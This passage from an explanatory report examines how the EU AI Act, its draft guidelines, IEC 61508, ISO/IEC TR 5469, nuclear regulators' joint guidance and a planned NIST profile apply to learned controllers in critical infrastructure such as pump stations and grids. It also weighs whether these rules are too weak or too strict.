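The two examples of grid anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, because in both the AI informs a person who then decides. The Commission says elsewhere that human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the list, yet it leaves one of the two out partly because of the operator's check. The forecasting example is also odd, because the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply but sees no direct link to harm.

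Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if its user is an organisation that a member state has formally designated as critical. Two water companies could therefore run identical software on identical pumps, and only the designated one would have a high-risk system. Companies should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This is consistent with using protective layers, because a controller's mistakes matter less when an independent shutdown system can catch them. But the draft sets no minimum reliability for the backup, so one that fails one time in three when needed would count, as would one that fails one time in 150.

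By these tests, most of the learned controllers in the earlier cases probably fall outside point 2. The cooling controllers and radio programs aim to save energy or improve service. Natural gas treatment is on the list, but the companies at Fadhili describe savings and fewer manual interventions, with separate safety functions in place. Grid voltage control is the most likely to qualify, because unsafe voltages can damage equipment and cause a blackout.

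The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft also predates the final wording of the new definition, and its infrastructure chapter is narrower than that definition. The chapter limits safety components to six protective functions, such as detecting danger or triggering a safe stop. A pump optimiser that could burst a water main performs none of these functions, but it is a safety component under the law's second test. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such a conflict.

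### What a provider must show

The main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, and prepare technical documentation and instructions. The system must record events automatically, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. The provider must also run a quality management system and monitor the product after sale.

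These requirements cover much of what an engineer would want to know, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. But unlike the safety integrity levels, the Act does not set a maximum rate of dangerous failures. The provider states the system's accuracy in the instructions, but readers still have to work out what that means in failures per hour.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure assess their own products. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. A utility buying a water-pressure monitor can still demand an independent review of it.

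A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe a daily retraining procedure in advance, with its tests and limits, and avoid a new assessment each day. This is reasonable if the procedure reliably rejects bad models. The assessor has to judge the tests and limits, since nobody will examine most of the retrained models.

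These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Without the others, each company has to decide for itself what level of robustness is appropriate.

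Even after December 2027, many systems will be exempt from the new duties for a time. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. It's unclear whether new weights from retraining would count as a significant change. The rule gives suppliers a reason to get products onto the market before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even where a redesign would make them safer.

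For AI in machinery, the amendment moves most requirements into the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add matching safety requirements there by August 2028. A learned controller for a rotating blade would then come under the same law as the blade's guard, which should make the two easier to assess together.

### One model in an office and in a pump station

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These rules apply however the model is used. A provider must document its model, give information to companies that build products on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines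 of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Staff at a water utility might use such a model to search pump manuals, and an engineering firm might then build the same model into the software that chooses the pump speeds. The model rules apply in both cases, but whether the high-risk rules also apply depends on the software's purpose and the station's other protection. The table assumes that the utility has critical status.

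| Use of the model | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching manuals | No | It only informs staff |
| Choosing pump speeds to save electricity, with separate pressure protection | Probably not | The purpose is efficiency, and the separate system should prevent harm |
| Choosing pump speeds to save electricity, without separate protection | Yes under the definition, unclear under the draft guidelines | A wrong speed could burst a main, or lower the pressure until polluted groundwater enters the pipes |
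| Detecting dangerous pressure and stopping the pumps | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm |

A firm can't avoid the rules by splitting a task among several AI programs, because the European Commission would assess them as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

In the last two cases, the engineering firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the model a new purpose. It then has to document the risks of a model it didn't train. The amended law therefore requires the original provider to supply documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give technical access for testing.

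The original provider owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. OpenAI's ban on automating high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review may not be clear enough, since OpenAI still permits such uses with review. Anthropic would find it even harder to claim the exemption, because it explicitly allows customers to control hazardous machinery under certain conditions. But either company could add a sentence to its terms ruling out such changes, and the engineering firm would then have to find another supplier or do without the information.

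In late 2026, the language model that answers questions about pumps is already subject to enforceable rules. But the Act places almost no requirements on a small network that sets the pump speeds, even one with no separate protection, because it isn't a general-purpose model and the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

### Why a neural network does not fit IEC 61508

The AI Act leaves the details of safe design to technical standards, and functional-safety engineers already have one for software, Part 3 of IEC 61508. It calls for a chain of evidence from each safety requirement to the finished program. For the requirement "close the inlet valve when the level reaches 9 metres", an engineer writes a specification, designs a module, codes it and tests it, and a reviewer can trace the line of code that compares the level with 9 back to the requirement.

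A network trained on old tank records has no such line. As with the ACAS Xu networks, nobody can trace its weights back to a requirement or show that none of them causes unwanted behavior.

Ordinary measures of test coverage also fail for neural networks. For conventional code, engineers can count how many statements and branches their tests have run, and an untested branch could contain an undetected fault. A typical neural network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can execute every line of the program, giving 100% statement coverage, without providing any evidence about other inputs.

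These problems help explain the doubts that Ladkin reported among the engineers revising the standard. The current (2010) edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, though that advice was written with older techniques in mind.

Formal verification weakens the objection for very small networks. A proof that the network closes the valve at every level from 9 metres upwards, whatever the other inputs, is arguably better evidence than a code review. But a requirement simple enough to prove this way can often be written as one line of code. The hard cases are those where a network might be worth having because nobody can write the rule, such as recognising a person near a machine from a camera image.

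The international standards bodies made a first attempt at this problem in 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods, and for the third no known methods give enough confidence. The report also distinguishes uses of AI by their relation to the safety function:

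| Relation to the safety function | Example |
|---|---|
| AI is part of it | A network decides when to close the inlet valve |
| AI helps engineers develop it | A language model drafts code for the shutdown system |
| AI is outside it but can affect it | A learned controller runs close to a limit and triggers more shutdowns |
| AI is outside it and cannot affect it | A maintenance forecast runs on a separate office network |

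Most learned controllers in plants belong in the third row, which is often overlooked because the controller has no safety function of its own. If a shutdown system fails on one demand in 150 and the controller creates one demand a year, the system will fail when needed about once in 150 years. If the controller creates one demand a month, that failure will occur about once in 12.5 years, even with the same shutdown system.

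A technical report only provides information, so a company can't claim to comply with it. The report's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Engineers were still drafting it in July 2025. Ladkin, who had published a critique of the earlier report, described the new document as much more detailed and more rigorous about how to develop and use networks. It is meant to explain how engineers can use "encapsulated" networks, which are surrounded by conventional components that limit the effect of their errors, in systems that nominally fall under IEC 61508. These components are much like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

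With encapsulation, the network itself isn't expected to satisfy Part 3, so safety depends on how much the components around it can compensate. If the network issues a valve command, a surrounding component can check the pressure and block the command. Encapsulation helps much less when the network detects people in camera images, because there may be no simple check that would reveal a missed person.

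### Nuclear plants and a US profile

Nuclear regulators have based their approach to AI on their existing safety rules. In September 2024, the regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles and creates no new legal duties. The regulators wanted operators to start from established nuclear engineering, including redundancy and separation between systems, and to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how independently the AI acts. An advisory tool for scheduling inspections may therefore need far less safety evidence than a system that moves control rods.

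In the EU, AI safety components in nuclear energy production fall outside Annex III, point 2 of the AI Act, because separate treaties and laws cover nuclear safety. The draft guidelines leave open the possibility that AI in a nuclear plant's electrical transmission equipment is high-risk. A nuclear plant still needs a licence, and its regulator can ask for evidence well beyond what the AI Act requires.

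NIST is preparing guidance for all sixteen US critical infrastructure sectors. In April it announced, in *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), that it would write a critical-infrastructure profile, a version of its general AI risk management framework adapted to that field. The profile should help operators tell developers precisely what they need, including deterministic behaviour, explanations, gradual loss of performance instead of sudden failure, and fail-safe operation. No draft seems to have appeared by early December.

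Some of the examples in the note match the best practice in the earlier cases. They include monitoring systems that detect when conditions leave the "verified regions of validity", and robots with simple deterministic backups. Others are ambitious. Sheh and Stanley mention AI that keeps a system stable with verifiable performance guarantees, which current tools can't yet provide for anything as large as a regional grid. Determinism alone is little evidence of safety, as the ACAS Xu collisions showed.

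A clear common vocabulary would be useful even without legal force. A utility can compare suppliers if it asks each one for the controller's operating envelope, the time the backup needs and the number of tests, but it learns little by asking for a "safe and trustworthy" controller.

### Are the rules too weak?

Almost none of the present rules would have stopped a poorly tested controller from going into operation in 2026. The joint guidance is voluntary, NIST's profile doesn't exist yet, and the EU's duties for infrastructure begin in a year. Suppliers will then classify and assess their own systems, and most learned controllers will probably fall outside those duties because their stated purpose is to save energy.

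That last gap is the most serious, because a controller's stated purpose is a poor indicator of the damage it can do. The learned controller at Yokkaichi saves steam by moving two valves on a column full of flammable gas. The law's second test, based on the consequences of failure, could close the gap, but the Commission's draft gives that test little weight for infrastructure.

Other rules besides the AI Act already protect critical infrastructure. The operator of a hazardous plant must carry out a hazard analysis and maintain its interlocks whether a person, a PID loop or a neural network controls the process, and Europe's laws on major industrial hazards apply in every case. Electricity, water and aviation also have their own regulators. A second set of duties under the AI Act might add paperwork without making these systems safer.

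This reply is convincing for hazards that the old analysis covered, but less so for hazards that learned control introduces, such as a controller that moves into unfamiliar conditions or triggers the interlocks too often. Existing rules normally require a new hazard analysis after a significant change to a plant. However, it is mostly up to staff whether to treat a retrained model as a significant change, and North America's rules for grid software may not require them to record the retraining.

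### Do the rules block safer technology?

The opposite complaint, that the rules discourage useful AI, was part of the case for the 2026 amendment. The European Parliament and Council concluded that the old definition of a safety component could cover more systems than the danger justified, and that compliance had cost more than expected.

One version of this complaint concerns AI that adds protection. Suppose a water utility can afford either a learned pump optimiser or a learned detector that warns of burst pipes. If the utility has separate pressure protection, the high-risk duties probably won't apply to the optimiser. They may all apply to the detector because its purpose is to prevent harm, even though it only raises an alarm and the optimiser can cause damage. Similarly, one of the Commission's examples of high-risk AI is a system that recognises overweight vehicles on weak bridges,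 although the draft describes it as an additional safeguard that isn't needed to run the bridge.

The detector can do some harm. False alarms take up staff time, and after a few quiet years the utility may cut back its other inspections. A missed burst then matters much more because the utility depends on the detector. The draft partly allows for this by exempting some warnings that are only one precaution among several. A clearer rule would impose heavy duties only where nothing else would catch a silent failure of the AI.

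Requiring human approval can also make a plant less safe. A person can't approve 100 radio commands a second, and a grid operator facing 1,000 alarms an hour may approve everything. The joint guidance recommends that operators limit AI control without a human, so some is still allowed. But a strict regulator or a nervous manager could read the guidance as a ban and keep tired people adjusting valves by hand overnight.

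IEC 61508 may also block better safety functions. Cameras with neural networks can recognise a person near a machine in situations where a light beam or pressure mat would miss them. If the network can't meet Part 3, a factory can still pay to install the camera as an extra, but can't claim any risk reduction from the camera under the standard, even if it would prevent injuries.

For many plants, though, conventional technology can provide the same protection. At Buncefield, petrol kept flowing into a tank whose gauge showed a constant level. A learned model might have detected the contradiction, but a few lines of ordinary code comparing the flow with the level would have done so too. The agencies' advice to look for an established solution first is sound in such cases, and following it sacrifices little safety.

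Both complaints are hard to judge because so little operating data is public. Regulators could require operators of learned controllers in hazardous plants to report how often the controller hands over to its backup and how often interlocks act, compared with the same plant before the learned controller was installed. The case for heavier duties would be weaker if interlocks acted no more often than before, and regulators would know before an accident if they acted several times as often.
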